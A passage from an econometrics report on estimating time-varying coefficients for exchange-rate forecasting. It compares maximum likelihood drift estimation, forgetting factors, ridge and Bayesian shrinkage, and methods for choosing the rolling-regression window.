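A positive estimate of $\lambda$ is more likely to be too high than too low. In Stock and Watson's simulations with $\lambda T = 5$ and a diffuse start, 35 percent of the estimates were zero and 36 percent were above the true value, so about 55 percent of the positive estimates were too high. When the first coefficient was an unknown constant, about 66 percent of the positive estimates were too high. The estimate is positive mainly in samples where the noise happens to resemble slow movement, and in those samples it overstates the drift.

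The waves that explained the zero estimates also show how far the positive ones can stray. With $c = \lambda T$ and a diffuse start, the log-likelihood of the local-level model in a large sample is, apart from a constant,

$$\ell(c) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left[\ln\left(1+\frac{c^2}{k^2\pi^2}\right) + \frac{w_k^2}{1+c^2/(k^2\pi^2)}\right]$$

The estimate exceeds a given $c$ whenever this function is still rising at $c$, except in the rare samples where the function has two peaks. At $c = 5$, the formula's result is within about a percentage point of Stock and Watson's 36 percent.

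With 100 months of data and a constant coefficient, the formula implies that the estimate of $\lambda$ exceeds 0.05 in about 10 percent of samples. If the true $\lambda$ is 0.01, the estimate exceeds 0.05 in about 11 percent of samples and is zero in another 60 percent. So roughly seven estimates in ten are either zero or more than five times too large.

More moving coefficients make this worse if each has its own drift variance. With five constant coefficients on uncorrelated predictors, the chance that at least one estimate of $\lambda$ exceeds 0.05 is about 41 percent. If all five share a single $\lambda$, the chance falls below 1 percent, because false signs of movement in one coefficient have to outweigh the absence of such signs in the other four. Few simulations have directly tested maximum likelihood with many coefficients. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter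 Model* reports 21-coefficient experiments in which the estimates exaggerated movement about threefold in noisy samples, but those estimates came from regressions instead of maximum likelihood.

In the worst case, the model attributes almost everything to drift. Auger-Méthé and colleagues examined some of their bad simulations and found that the estimated measurement error was close to zero, so the estimated hidden variable nearly copied the data. In a TVP regression, this would mean explaining each month's exchange-rate change with a new set of coefficients. Fixing the measurement error at its true value cut the share of bad cases from 30 to 5 percent. A forecaster can similarly fix $\sigma$ for a currency, since the predictors explain so little that the standard deviation of the exchange-rate change is already a good estimate of it.

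A jump in one coefficient can also distort the estimated path of another. Lucchetti and Valentini (2024), in *Linear models with time-varying parameters*, simulated 128 observations with two coefficients that each jumped once. Maximum likelihood followed the jumps quickly but gave the first coefficient a spurious peak around observation 40, close to where the second one jumped. In another run, with constant coefficients, the estimated paths stayed almost flat. That run offers only limited reassurance, because when a coefficient is constant, about two samples in three should give an estimate of zero for the variance of its changes.

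### What excess movement costs

The cost of a gain that is too high follows from one equation. Take a predictor with $x_t^2 = 1$, set $\sigma^2 = 1$, and let $d_t$ be the gap between the true coefficient and the estimate used to forecast month $t$. The filter corrects a share $K$ of the gap, but it also lets in a share $K$ of the regression error, and then the true coefficient drifts by $v_{t+1}$:

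$$d_{t+1} = (1-K)d_t - Kx_t\varepsilon_t + v_{t+1}$$

If the gap has variance $D$ in the long run, then $D = (1-K)^2D + K^2 + q$, which gives

$$D = \frac{K^2+q}{2K-K^2}$$

The MSFE is $1 + D$. The $K^2$ part of $D$ comes from noise in the estimate and grows with the gain, while the $q$ part comes from the estimate's delay in following the true coefficient and shrinks as the gain rises. $D$ is smallest when $K^2 = q(1-K)$, which gives the Kalman filter's long-run gain for the correct $q$.

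| Gain used | Increase in MSFE, constant coefficient | True λ = 0.01 | True λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.02 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.10 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.20 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.2% |

In the bottom rows the true drift hardly matters, because almost all of the error is noise.

These increases in MSFE roughly add up across coefficients when the predictors are uncorrelated and the gain is small. Estimating five constant coefficients with a gain of 0.05 therefore raises the MSFE by about 13 percent, which is large when the predictors explain only a few percent of the variance of exchange-rate changes. With a predictive $R^2$ of 3 percent, a forecaster who knew the coefficients would have an MSFE 3 percent below the random walk's. If the model lets one constant coefficient vary, the ratio of its MSFE to the random walk's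 is $0.97 \times 1.026$, or 0.995. With five, the ratio is $0.97 \times 1.128$, or 1.09, so the model forecasts clearly worse than the random walk even though the relationship is real and stable. To beat the random walk with five coefficients, the model would need a gain below about 0.012.

### Counting effective parameters

Overfitting is easy to recognize in an ordinary regression with 40 predictors and 300 observations. A TVP model with five predictors looks much smaller, but it has 1,500 coefficients, one per predictor and month. The drift variance ties neighbouring months together, and the effective degrees of freedom measure how much freedom remains. The idea is to ask how much the fitted value for each month changes when that month's observation changes by one unit, and to add up the answers:

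$$\text{edf} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial \hat y_t}{\partial y_t}$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the fitted value from the smoothed path. A constant coefficient has an edf of 1, and a path that passes through every observation has an edf of $T$. For one coefficient with $x_t^2 = 1$ and a small $\lambda$, the waves give

$$\text{edf} = \frac{1 + \lambda T\coth(\lambda T)}{2} \approx \frac{1+\lambda T}{2}$$

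where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent and the approximation is good once $\lambda T$ is above 2.

| λ | Effective parameters per coefficient, 100 months | The same, 300 months | Long-run increase in MSFE if the coefficient is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 2.5% |
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 5.0% |

Five coefficients with $\lambda = 0.05$ thus use nearly 40 effective parameters in a sample of 300 months. The last column is based on the OLS result that estimating $k$ coefficients from $T$ observations raises the MSFE by about $k/T$. A moving coefficient uses about $\lambda/2$ effective parameters per month, however long the sample. As a rule of thumb, each coefficient that moves only with noise raises the MSFE by about $\lambda/2$, and more data will not reduce this increase unless they lower the estimate of $\lambda$.

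### Warning signs

Several symptoms are visible without knowing the true coefficients:

- The model fits well in-sample and forecasts badly. Fitted to pure noise over 300 months, five coefficients with $\lambda = 0.05$ would have smoothed paths that explain nearly a fifth of the variance. Constant coefficients would explain 1.7 percent. Out of sample, the same model would have an MSFE roughly 12 percent above the random walk's.
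- A path jumps in a single extreme month. With $\sigma = 3$ percent and a gain of 0.05, a four-standard-deviation surprise moves the coefficient by 0.6 at once. If the surprise was noise, half of the jump will still be there 14 months later. The forecaster can treat that month as missing, re-estimate, and see whether the rest of the path survives.
- The estimated variances change sharply when another year of data arrives. Twelve months added to 300 should barely matter. If $\hat\lambda$ goes from 0 to 0.04, the likelihood is probably flat or has two peaks, and next year's estimate may be just as different.
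- The paths of two coefficients, such as an intercept and a slope, mirror each other. The data can then probably identify only their combined effect.
- A plot shows smoothed coefficients as though forecasters had known them at the time. A smoothed path can turn neatly at a policy change only because it uses later data.

Different estimation methods may also produce different coefficient paths. Lucchetti and Valentini compared maximum likelihood with a method-of-moments estimator of the same random-walk model, a kernel estimator that averages nearby observations, and flexible least squares, which penalizes coefficient changes. In simulations with smoothly drifting coefficients, the four methods were about equally accurate. On 300 quarters of US data relating unemployment to the output gap, the paths from maximum likelihood and the moments estimator had a correlation of only 0.66, although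 both assume the same model. With one version of the kernel estimator, the correlation was 0.21.

The regression's badly autocorrelated errors probably explain part of the disagreement between the methods, since a moving coefficient can absorb persistence that the model leaves out. But adding lags didn't make the methods agree. When a coefficient's estimated path depends this much on the method, it is unsafe to interpret its turning points economically.

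### Fewer moving coefficients, or one speed for all

The simplest remedy is to hold most coefficients constant. Schlicht (2019), in *VC*, builds this option into the moments estimator just mentioned, letting the user keep the drift variances of chosen coefficients close to zero and estimate the others. Reducing the number of time-varying coefficients from five to one cuts the noise by about four fifths.

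This assumes that the forecaster knows which coefficients move. The forecaster should choose them on economic grounds, such as a change in how a central bank responds to inflation, because picking whichever of five estimated paths moved most would select the noisiest one. A wrong choice also distorts the estimates, because a coefficient that is free to move will pick up the movement of those held fixed.

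A common $\lambda$ assumes instead that all coefficients drift at the same speed once the predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale. Stock and Watson find this appealing because it makes the amount of movement comparable across variables. It also pools the evidence across coefficients, so false alarms become much rarer. But if only one coefficient in five moves, with $\lambda = 0.02$, the common estimate will tend towards $0.02/\sqrt5$, or about 0.009. The filter then follows the moving coefficient too slowly and lets its estimates of the other four drift, although those coefficients are constant.

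For monthly exchange rates, a fixed intercept and a common $\lambda$ for the slopes are a sensible default. Separate drift variances are worth trying only with a strong reason to expect the slopes to drift at different speeds.

### Choosing the speed by past forecast errors

The forecaster can run the filter at several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the smallest past forecast errors, instead of maximizing the likelihood. The forecaster can measure those errors at the horizon that matters, such as twelve months, and the ranking doesn't require them to be normally distributed.

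Choosing $\lambda$ by past forecast performance is closer to maximum likelihood than it seems, because the likelihood is also computed from one-step forecast errors. Past forecasts do little to distinguish between similar gains. In a regression with one constant coefficient, a gain of 0.05 gives an MSFE 2 percent larger than a gain of 0.01, but it would take more than 60 years of monthly forecasts for that difference to reach two standard errors. With five coefficients, it would still take about 12 years.

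Averaging over several speeds is therefore usually safer than picking one. Müller and Petalas (2007), in *Efficient Estimation of the Parameter Path in Unstable Time Series Models*, give a simple way to do this. They estimate the path at ten values of $c = \lambda T$, from 0 to 45 in steps of 5, and average the paths with weights proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2ce^{-c}}{1-e^{-2c}}}\;\exp\left(-\tfrac12 qLL(c)\right)$$

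Here $qLL(c)$ is a stability statistic that becomes more negative as the evidence for drift at speed $c$ grows. The square root, which penalises flexibility, equals 1 at $c = 0$ and 0.03 at $c = 10$, so with one coefficient the evidence must favour drift by a factor of 33 before a path with $c = 10$ gets as much weight as a constant one.

Müller and Petalas chose their grid to cover most of the instability that matters in macroeconomic data, and they suggest $c = 10$ for anyone who wants a single value. Their grid is too coarse for currencies. With 300 months, the steps are 0.017 in $\lambda$, so the first positive value is near the top of the plausible range. A grid of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 would be better. Equal starting weights on the original grid also give constant coefficients only one-tenth of the weight, since only one of its ten points represents them.

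### Forgetting factors

A forgetting factor avoids estimating the drift variance altogether. Call it $\delta$, a number slightly below one. In the prediction step, instead of adding $Q$, the filter divides the coefficient covariance by $\delta$:

$$P_{t|t-1} = \frac{1}{\delta}P_{t-1|t-1}$$

An observation that is $i$ periods old then has a weight of $\delta^i$. For one coefficient with $x_t^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the steady state requires $P = P/[(1+P)\delta]$, so $1 + P = 1/\delta$ and the gain is

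$$K = \frac{P}{1+P} = 1-\delta$$

The earlier table therefore applies directly. A factor of 0.99 raises MSFE by 0.5 percent for each constant coefficient, and a factor of 0.95 raises it by 2.6 percent.

The same factor discounts old observations faster in monthly data than in quarterly data. Prüser (2018), in *Adaptive learning from model space*, notes that in quarterly data an observation from five years ago has about 80 percent of the latest one's weight with a factor of 0.99, and about 35 percent with 0.95. In monthly data these weights are 55 and 5 percent. The monthly equivalent of a quarterly factor of 0.95 is its cube root, 0.983.

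Forgetting assumes that coefficients drift faster the less the forecaster knows about them, which can go wrong when a predictor stops moving. If an interest differential stays at its mean for six years, the data contain no information about its slope, but a monthly forgetting factor of 0.95 inflates the variance of the slope estimate 40-fold. When the differential next moves by one standard deviation, two thirds of the first forecast error goes into the slope. With random-walk drift of similar speed, the variance grows only about fivefold, and about a fifth of the error goes into the slope.

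The forecaster can again average over forgetting factors instead of choosing one. Prüser treats each factor as a separate model and weights the models by how well they predicted recent outcomes. For US inflation, forecasts were better when the coefficients could change faster, and letting the data choose between 0.95 and 0.99 helped avoid a bad choice. Inflation is much easier to predict than a currency, so these values are not a recommendation for exchange rates. The weights depend on another forgetting factor, which sets how quickly the method discounts old forecasting performance. If that factor is too low, the weights will follow noise too.

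### Drift as a ridge regression

Ridge regression is ordinary regression with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, and it works even with more coefficients than observations. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions*, shows that a TVP model with random-walk coefficients is a case of it. (The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the article in 2025.) The first step is to write each coefficient as its starting value plus all the changes so far, $\beta_t = \beta_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_t$. With one predictor, the regression becomes

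$$y_t = x_t\beta_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t}x_tu_s + \varepsilon_t$$

Each change $u_s$ now has its own regressor, which is zero before month $s$ and equals the predictor from then on. Penalizing the squared changes gives the sum that the Kalman smoother minimizes, so the two methods estimate identical paths if they use the same variances. The penalty on each squared change is $1/q$, which is 10,000 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 400 for $\lambda = 0.05$. The starting value $\beta_0$ should have little or no penalty, or the whole path will shrink towards zero.

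With five predictors and 300 months, solving the rewritten model directly requires inverting a matrix with 1,500 rows, but an equivalent formula needs only one with 300 rows. In Goulet Coulombe's tests, fitting and tuning a small model on a sample of this length took less than five seconds.

The researcher can choose the penalty $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which involves leaving out part of the sample, estimating the coefficient path from the rest, predicting the omitted observations, and repeating this for each part and each candidate penalty. Goulet Coulombe argues that this avoids the pile-up problem, which comes from choosing $\lambda$ by in-sample likelihood, a method nobody would use in an ordinary ridge regression.

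That argument is too strong. The likelihood in a TVP model averages over all possible coefficient paths rather than using only the best-fitting one, so it already penalizes flexibility. Cross-validation relies on the same short sample and may well select the largest penalty on offer, which amounts to constant coefficients. It is also less suited to forecasting, because an omitted month in 2010 has data on both sides, whereas a forecast has data on one side only. Goulet Coulombe acknowledges the concern, but cites a proof that the method works if the errors are not autocorrelated and reports that it often does well in macroeconomic forecasting. One-month exchange-rate changes roughly meet that condition, but overlapping twelve-month changes do not, and leaving out single months would then make fast drift look far too good.

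A second round of estimation lets each coefficient change at its own speed. The researcher uses the first set of paths to estimate how much each coefficient moves and how volatile the errors are in each month, then reruns the ridge regression with weights based on these estimates. In simulations of small models, this version recovered the true paths as well as the usual Bayesian methods did, and sometimes better. In forecasting tests, it improved predictions of interest rates and inflation.

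Two variants limit movement further. A sparse version repeats the reweighting until some coefficients stop moving. It suits cases where only a few coefficients drift, but Goulet Coulombe warns that it can hold constant many coefficients whose small movements matter together. A reduced-rank version lets a few common factors drive all the coefficients, which makes sense if one policy change affects several of them. It performs badly if the coefficients move for unrelated reasons.

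### Bayesian shrinkage

Bayesian methods restrain drift with a prior distribution that favours small drift variances. A convenient form splits the coefficient into a constant and a standardized random walk:

$$\beta_t = \beta_0 + \omega\tilde\beta_t, \qquad \tilde\beta_t = \tilde\beta_{t-1} + \tilde v_t, \qquad \tilde v_t \sim N(0,1)$$

The drift standard deviation $\omega$ now acts like an ordinary regression coefficient, so a prior centred on zero pulls $\omega$ towards zero and $\beta$ towards a constant. Statisticians call this form noncentered, and work on it continues, for example in *Fitting time-varying parameter models via partially noncentered parametrizations* (2026).

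A forecaster can get much of the effect without Bayesian software. With one $\lambda$ and a normal prior with standard deviation $s$, the forecaster subtracts $\lambda^2/(2s^2)$ from the log-likelihood at each grid value of $\lambda$. If $s = 0.02$, this penalty is 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.02$ and 3.1 at $\lambda = 0.05$. It is then better to average the forecasts over the grid than to use the $\lambda$ with the highest penalized log-likelihood, because the penalty is smallest at $\lambda = 0$ and picking the maximum would make estimates of zero even more common.

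A single prior scale treats all coefficients alike. Newer priors combine a global scale, which pulls all drift variances towards zero, with a local scale for each coefficient, which allows a few of the variances to stay large. The best known is the horseshoe. *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models* (2025) reports that the horseshoe gave accurate estimates even in models with too many lags, and that such priors usually forecast better than purely global ones. Most of that evidence concerns which variables belong in a model, which is easier to learn from data than how fast a coefficient drifts.

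The most recent versions also let the amount of shrinkage change over time. In the R package *dsp* (2026), the scale of each coefficient's movement depends on its own recent past, which lets a coefficient stay still for years, move for a while, and settle again. This fits policy changes better than steady drift does, but a short sample may contain only one or two such episodes, so the prior will determine much of the result.

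Priors don't remove the uncertainty, either. In one example in *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models*, the credible intervals were so wide that it was no longer clear whether two of the coefficients changed over time or stayed constant.

### When restraint hides real drift

Each of these remedies can flatten the estimated path of a coefficient that really changes. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) shows how this happens with a prior on coefficient changes, where each estimate is a weighted average of the previous coefficient and the value that best fits the new data. With strong shrinkage, all the weight is on the previous coefficient, and the new data no longer affect the estimate.

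The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a coefficient declines over the whole sample along half a cycle of a wave. If the model fixes $\lambda$ in advance, the smoothed path shows a fraction

$$\frac{(\lambda T)^2}{(\lambda T)^2 + \pi^2}$$

of that movement on average. With 300 months, this is 96 percent for $\lambda = 0.05$, 78 percent for 0.02, 48 percent for 0.01, and only 4 percent for 0.002. A rise and fall within the sample is harder to see. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the path would show 19 percent of a full cycle.

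A flat estimated path is therefore weak evidence of a constant coefficient if the researcher chose a tight prior. Goulet Coulombe makes this point about Bayesian studies, many of which set the amount of drift close to a value from one influential article and then find little drift. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* compares Bayesian and OLS estimates for US interest rates, inflation and unemployment. The Bayesian coefficient paths were practically flat, while OLS on the same data gave large swings, including a dip in the interest-rate coefficients in the early 1980s. Given how much that OLS method exaggerates movement, the true amount of movement may be anywhere between the two estimates.

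Coefficient paths are even more likely to be flat in large models. A model with many predictors needs a heavier penalty to forecast well, so Goulet Coulombe thinks its coefficients are unlikely to show much movement. Flat paths in such a model therefore reflect the number of predictors as much as the economy.

Too much restraint also makes forecasts worse. With 300 months of data, holding a coefficient constant raises the MSFE by about $\lambda^2T/3 + 1/T$, again with $\sigma^2 = 1$. If the true $\lambda$ is 0.01, the increase is 1.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent from an excessive gain of 0.05. If $\lambda$ is 0.02, holding the coefficient constant is worse than using that gain, with an increase of 4.3 percent compared with 3.0 percent.

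To find out whether a prior is too tight, the forecaster can simulate exchange-rate data with the actual predictors and a known drift, say $\lambda = 0.02$, and estimate the model with the same prior. If the estimated paths are flat in the simulated data as well, the flat paths in the real data are weak evidence that the coefficients are stable. The forecaster can also double the prior scale and re-estimate. If the estimate of $\lambda$ doubles too, it comes from the prior, and the forecaster should report forecasts for both settings.

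## Setting up rolling OLS and choosing the window

Rolling OLS limits the influence of old data more crudely than a TVP model does, by dropping every observation older than the window. The forecaster chooses only the window length $L$, but Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2017) stress in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters* that forecasts are often sensitive to this choice.

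### The window and its weights

At date $t$, the forecaster regresses past exchange-rate changes on the predictors that preceded them, using the $L$ most recent complete pairs:

$$\hat b_t = \left(\sum_{j=h}^{h+L-1}x_{t-j}x_{t-j}'\right)^{-1}\sum_{j=h}^{h+L-1}x_{t-j}\,y_{t-j+h}$$

The sums start at $j = h$ because the outcomes of more recent pairs are still unknown. The forecast is $x_t'\hat b_t$. A month later, the forecaster adds the newest pair, drops the oldest, and runs the regression again.

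Studies measure window length in different ways. In the formulas of Rossi's 2013 survey and of Inoue and colleagues, a 120-month window at a twelve-month horizon contains 108 pairs, because the last twelve months have no outcome yet. This report measures window length by the number of pairs.

Rolling OLS gives equal weight to every pair inside the window and ignores older pairs, so if the coefficient drifts, it estimates roughly the coefficient's average over the window. With $L = 120$, that average is centred 60.5 months in the past for one-month forecasts and 71.5 months in the past for twelve-month forecasts.

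Equal weights also mean that each observation moves the estimate twice. With a standardized predictor, an observation with forecast error $u$ changes the slope by about $x_tu/L$ when it enters the window and by the opposite amount when it leaves. Suppose a currency rises 12 percentage points more than forecast in a month when the predictor is one standard deviation above its mean. With $L = 60$, the slope rises by about 0.2 that month and falls by the same amount five years later.

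Exponentially weighted least squares avoids the second jump. With a diffuse start, it gives the same estimates as the filter with forgetting factor $\delta$ from the previous section. Its estimates are as noisy as those of a rolling window of length

$$L = \frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}$$

so $\delta = 0.9835$ corresponds to 120 months. The average age of the data is then also the same, 60.5 months, but the weights have a different shape.

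Kernel estimators weight each observation by its age, using a function called the kernel and a bandwidth that sets the kernel's time scale. The forecaster chooses both. Rolling OLS is the special case in which the kernel covers only past observations and gives equal weight to all those in the window. The table compares rolling OLS with exponential weights and with a kernel whose weights decline linearly to zero after 160 months. All three estimates are equally noisy when the coefficient is constant.

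| Weights | Latest 60 months | Months 61–120 | Older | Average age in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, L = 120 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 60.5 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9835 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 60.5 |
| Linear decline over 160 months | 61% | 33% | 6% | 54 |

*Inference on stochastic time-varying coefficient models* (Giraitis, Kapetanios and Yates, 2010) shows that kernel estimators, which were developed for coefficients that change along a smooth, fixed path, also work when the coefficient moves at random, as in a TVP model. The estimates converge to the true path if the coefficient is persistent and bounded and if the bandwidth grows with the sample but becomes a shrinking share of it. The forecaster has to choose the bandwidth, which takes the place of the drift variance, so there is no variance estimate that could pile up at zero.

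Local linear regression is a variant that lets the coefficient change linearly within the window and uses its value at the end of the window for the forecast. This removes most of the delay in the estimate when the coefficient has a trend. However, estimating the coefficient at the end of the window roughly quadruples the variance, so a local linear fit on 120 months is about as noisy as rolling OLS on 30.

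### Noise against outdated data

The best window balances two errors. Suppose a standardized predictor's coefficient changes steadily by a total of $c$ over $T$ months. Rolling OLS lags behind by about half a window, so its bias is $cL/(2T)$. The variance from sampling noise is $\sigma^2/L$. Together they add

$$\frac{c^2L^2}{4T^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

to the MSFE. Setting the derivative to zero gives

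$$L^* = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

Inoue and colleagues prove the same rate, $T^{2/3}$, for any coefficient that changes smoothly and never stops changing. Eight times as much data, covering a change of the same total size, calls for a window only four times as long. (Random-walk drift leads to a different formula, which belongs with the comparison of the two methods.)

The rate alone doesn't give a forecaster a window, because $c$ is unknown. With $\sigma = 3$ percent and 300 months, the best window is 117 months if the coefficient changes by 1 over the sample, 74 if it changes by 2, and 186 if it changes by 0.5. Fortunately, the MSFE is fairly flat around the best value. For a total change of 1:

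| Window in months | Increase in MSFE from outdated data | From noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 120 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 240 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 300 | 2.8% | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Any window from about 60 to 240 months raises the MSFE by less than one percentage point more than the best window does. Very short windows raise it much more, and the problem grows with every predictor, because noise adds roughly $k/L$ to the MSFE for $k$ coefficients and a window of $L$ months. With five coefficients and a 24-month window, noise alone would raise the MSFE by more than 20 percent.

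### Convention and past forecast errors

Most researchers choose $L$ by convention, usually ten years. Inoue and colleagues cite Molodtsova and Papell, who forecast exchange rates from ten years of monthly data, and Stock and Watson, who forecast inflation from ten years of quarterly data. Ten years provides 120 monthly observations but only 40 quarterly ones, so estimating the same five coefficients adds about 4 percent to the MSFE with monthly data and 12.5 percent with quarterly data.

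Convention has one real advantage: the forecaster did not pick the window after seeing the results.

Alternatively, the forecaster can choose the window based on past forecast accuracy. This means forecasting, say, the last five years before the forecast date with each candidate window and keeping the window with the lowest MSFE. It is a form of cross-validation in which each forecast uses only earlier data.

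Choosing the window by past forecast errors works well when coefficients change a lot, but for exchange rates it has the same weakness as choosing $\lambda$ that way. With one constant coefficient, a 60-month window has an MSFE about 0.8 percent higher than a 120-month window, and it would take roughly 160 years of monthly forecasts for this difference to reach two standard errors. With five coefficients, it would take 32 years. Over five years, luck mostly determines which window has the lower MSFE.

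Pesaran and Timmermann, whose methods Inoue and colleagues include in their comparison, also suggest averaging forecasts across windows. If the predictor's variance is stable, an equal average of forecasts from windows of 60, 120 and 240 months puts 58 percent of the weight on the last five years, 25 percent on the five years before that, and 17 percent on the previous ten. If the coefficient is constant, the average is about as noisy as a forecast from a single 144-month window. Averaging seems better than trying to find the right window when the forecaster has no strong view about how fast the coefficient drifts.

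### The rule of Inoue, Jin and Rossi

Their rule aims directly at the forecast about to be made. The ideal window would minimize the squared difference between the rolling forecast $x_T'\hat b_L$ and the forecast from the true current coefficients. Those are unknown, so the rule replaces them with a local linear estimate $\tilde b$:

$$\hat L = \arg\min_L\;(\hat b_L - \tilde b)'x_Tx_T'(\hat b_L - \tilde b)$$

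The rule picks the window $L$ that minimizes $(x_T'\hat b_L - x_T'\tilde b)^2$, the squared difference between the rolling forecast and the local linear forecast. Because the formula includes the current predictors $x_T$, the chosen window can change from one month to the next even if the coefficients have hardly changed.

In practice the forecaster:

1. Tests whether the coefficients are constant, using Bai and Perron's test for breaks at unknown dates. If the test doesn't reject at the 5 percent level, the window is the full sample and the remaining steps fall away.
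2. Chooses the sample length $L_0$ for the local linear regression by cross-validation.
3. Regresses $y_{t+h}$ on $x_t$ and on $x_t(t-T)/T$ over those $L_0$ months. The coefficients on $x_t$ are $\tilde b$, since the second term is zero at the end of the sample.
4. Computes the criterion for every window from $1.5T^{2/3}$ (but at least 20) to $4T^{2/3}$ observations and keeps the lowest. With 300 months, this range is 67 to 179.

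The rule uses $\tilde b$ only to choose the rolling window because $\tilde b$ is noisy, and restricting the final forecast to ordinary rolling windows keeps out some of that noise. Inoue and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the rule does as well as if the forecaster knew the true coefficients when choosing the window. The proof requires $L_0$ to be much larger than the chosen window and excludes predictors with a unit root, so it may not apply to very persistent interest differentials.

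The table shows results from tests of the rule on simulated data, for one-step forecasts with 200 observations. Entries are ratios to the RMSFE of OLS on the full sample. In the last column, the window is chosen using the true coefficient, which no forecaster would know.

| What the coefficient does | Cross-validation | Inoue, Jin and Rossi's rule | Window chosen with the true coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
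| Intercept is constant | 1.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Intercept rises in a straight line | 0.590 | 0.553 | 0.511 |
| Intercept follows a random walk | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.805 |
| Slope follows a random walk | 0.830 | 0.815 | 0.707 |
| Coefficient on the series' own past follows a random walk | 1.020 | 1.052 | 0.998 |

The rule is clearly better than cross-validation only when the coefficient follows a smooth trend. For random-walk coefficients the advantage is one or two percent at best, and in the last row both methods do worse than the full sample. The large improvements over the full sample occur when drift is very fast. In the random-walk intercept case $\lambda$ is 0.1, five times the largest value in Rossi's grid for exchange rates.

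In the same simulations, with an information criterion choosing the window for both methods, extrapolation made local linear regression less accurate than rolling OLS unless the intercept had a trend. With 100 observations and a constant intercept, the RMSFE was 6.6 percent above the full-sample value for local linear regression and 1.1 percent above it for rolling OLS. When the intercept followed a random walk, the ratio of RMSFE to the full-sample value was 0.90 for local linear regression and 0.86 for rolling OLS. Local linear regression was much more accurate when the intercept had a trend, with a ratio of 0.54 against 0.71.

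On quarterly US data, the window-selection rule often gave output growth forecasts a lower RMSFE than a fixed window of 40 quarters, by 1.3 to 7.7 percent. It hardly helped at short horizons for inflation, where stability tests found less movement in the coefficients. The rule also did poorly in the 2007–2009 recession, which Inoue and colleagues attribute to an outlier.

Step 1 is the weak point for a currency. The stability tests discussed earlier usually miss drift as slow as a currency's, and there is no reason to expect Bai and Perron's test to do much better. The rule would then usually select the full sample, which amounts to recursive OLS. A maximum likelihood estimate of zero drift has the same effect.

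### Reporting only the window that worked

A researcher who tries many windows and reports the best one will find predictability too often. If ten windows gave independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40 percent. Forecasts from neighbouring windows are strongly correlated, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. Readers cannot correct for the search because they seldom know how many windows the researcher tried. The problem is particularly serious for exchange rates. Rossi finds that predictability tends to appear only for some countries and short periods, and some combination of currency, period and window nearly always looks good.

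Fixing the window length in advance avoids searching over lengths but can miss a good predictor. With $L = 40$, a useful fundamental may forecast poorly only because its coefficient is estimated too imprecisely.

Inoue and Rossi (2012), in *Out-Of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, address both problems by testing over a wide range of windows at once. They compute the usual test statistic comparing the model with the benchmark for every window in the range, then use either the largest value or the average. As with the QLR test for breaks, these statistics need their own critical values. They illustrate the tests with exchange-rate models.

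The researcher has to set the range of windows before looking at the results, because otherwise they can search for a favorable range just as they could for a favorable window. Forecasts from all windows should also cover the same months. Forecasts from a 60-month window can start five years earlier than those from a 120-month window, so if the researcher uses all available forecasts for each, a difference in RMSFE may reflect those five extra years and not the window length. Even without a formal test, a plot of the RMSFE ratio against $L$ over common forecast dates takes almost no work and is far more convincing than the ratio for a single window. If the ratio falls below one only for windows between 84 and 90 months, the improvement is probably luck.

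### Is drift the reason rolling regressions fail?

Meese and Rogoff had suggested that unstable coefficients were one reason exchange-rate models forecast poorly. Bacchetta, van Wincoop and Beutler (2010) tested this directly in *Can Parameter Instability Explain the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle?* and concluded that coefficient drift was not the reason.

Estimation noise can also make a rolling regression fit well and forecast badly, even when the coefficients are constant. In a model with a constant and five irrelevant predictors, noise makes the MSFE about 15 percent higher than the random walk's with a 40-month window and about 3 percent higher with a 200-month window.

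In-sample fit, by contrast, worsens as the window lengthens. The average $R^2$ of the same regression falls from 0.13 with 40 observations to 0.03 with 200. In a short window, the coefficients fit more of the noise, which raises the $R^2$ but adds error to the forecast.

Noise can also make constant coefficients look unstable. A coefficient's standard error is 2.2 times as large with 40 months as with 200, and a sample contains many more separate 40-month windows, so extreme estimates are more likely. A wide range of estimates across short windows is therefore weak evidence of drift. Long windows average away real changes that last only a few years, so a narrow range across them doesn't prove stability.

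To separate drift from noise, Bacchetta and colleagues calibrated a model to exchange-rate and fundamentals data, then generated artificial data from it with either constant or time-varying coefficients. They repeated Meese and Rogoff's forecasting exercise on the artificial data. Letting the coefficients vary either had very little effect on forecasting performance or changed it in the wrong direction to explain the puzzle.

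It may seem odd that drift can improve a model's forecasts relative to the random walk's, but a decomposition of the MSFE explains it. In a simplified form with one standardized predictor, let the coefficient $\beta_t$ vary around a mean of $b$, and let $\bar\beta_t$ be its average over the window. The model's MSFE minus the random walk's is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L} - b^2 + \text{Var}(\bar\beta_t) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\beta_t,\bar\beta_t)$$

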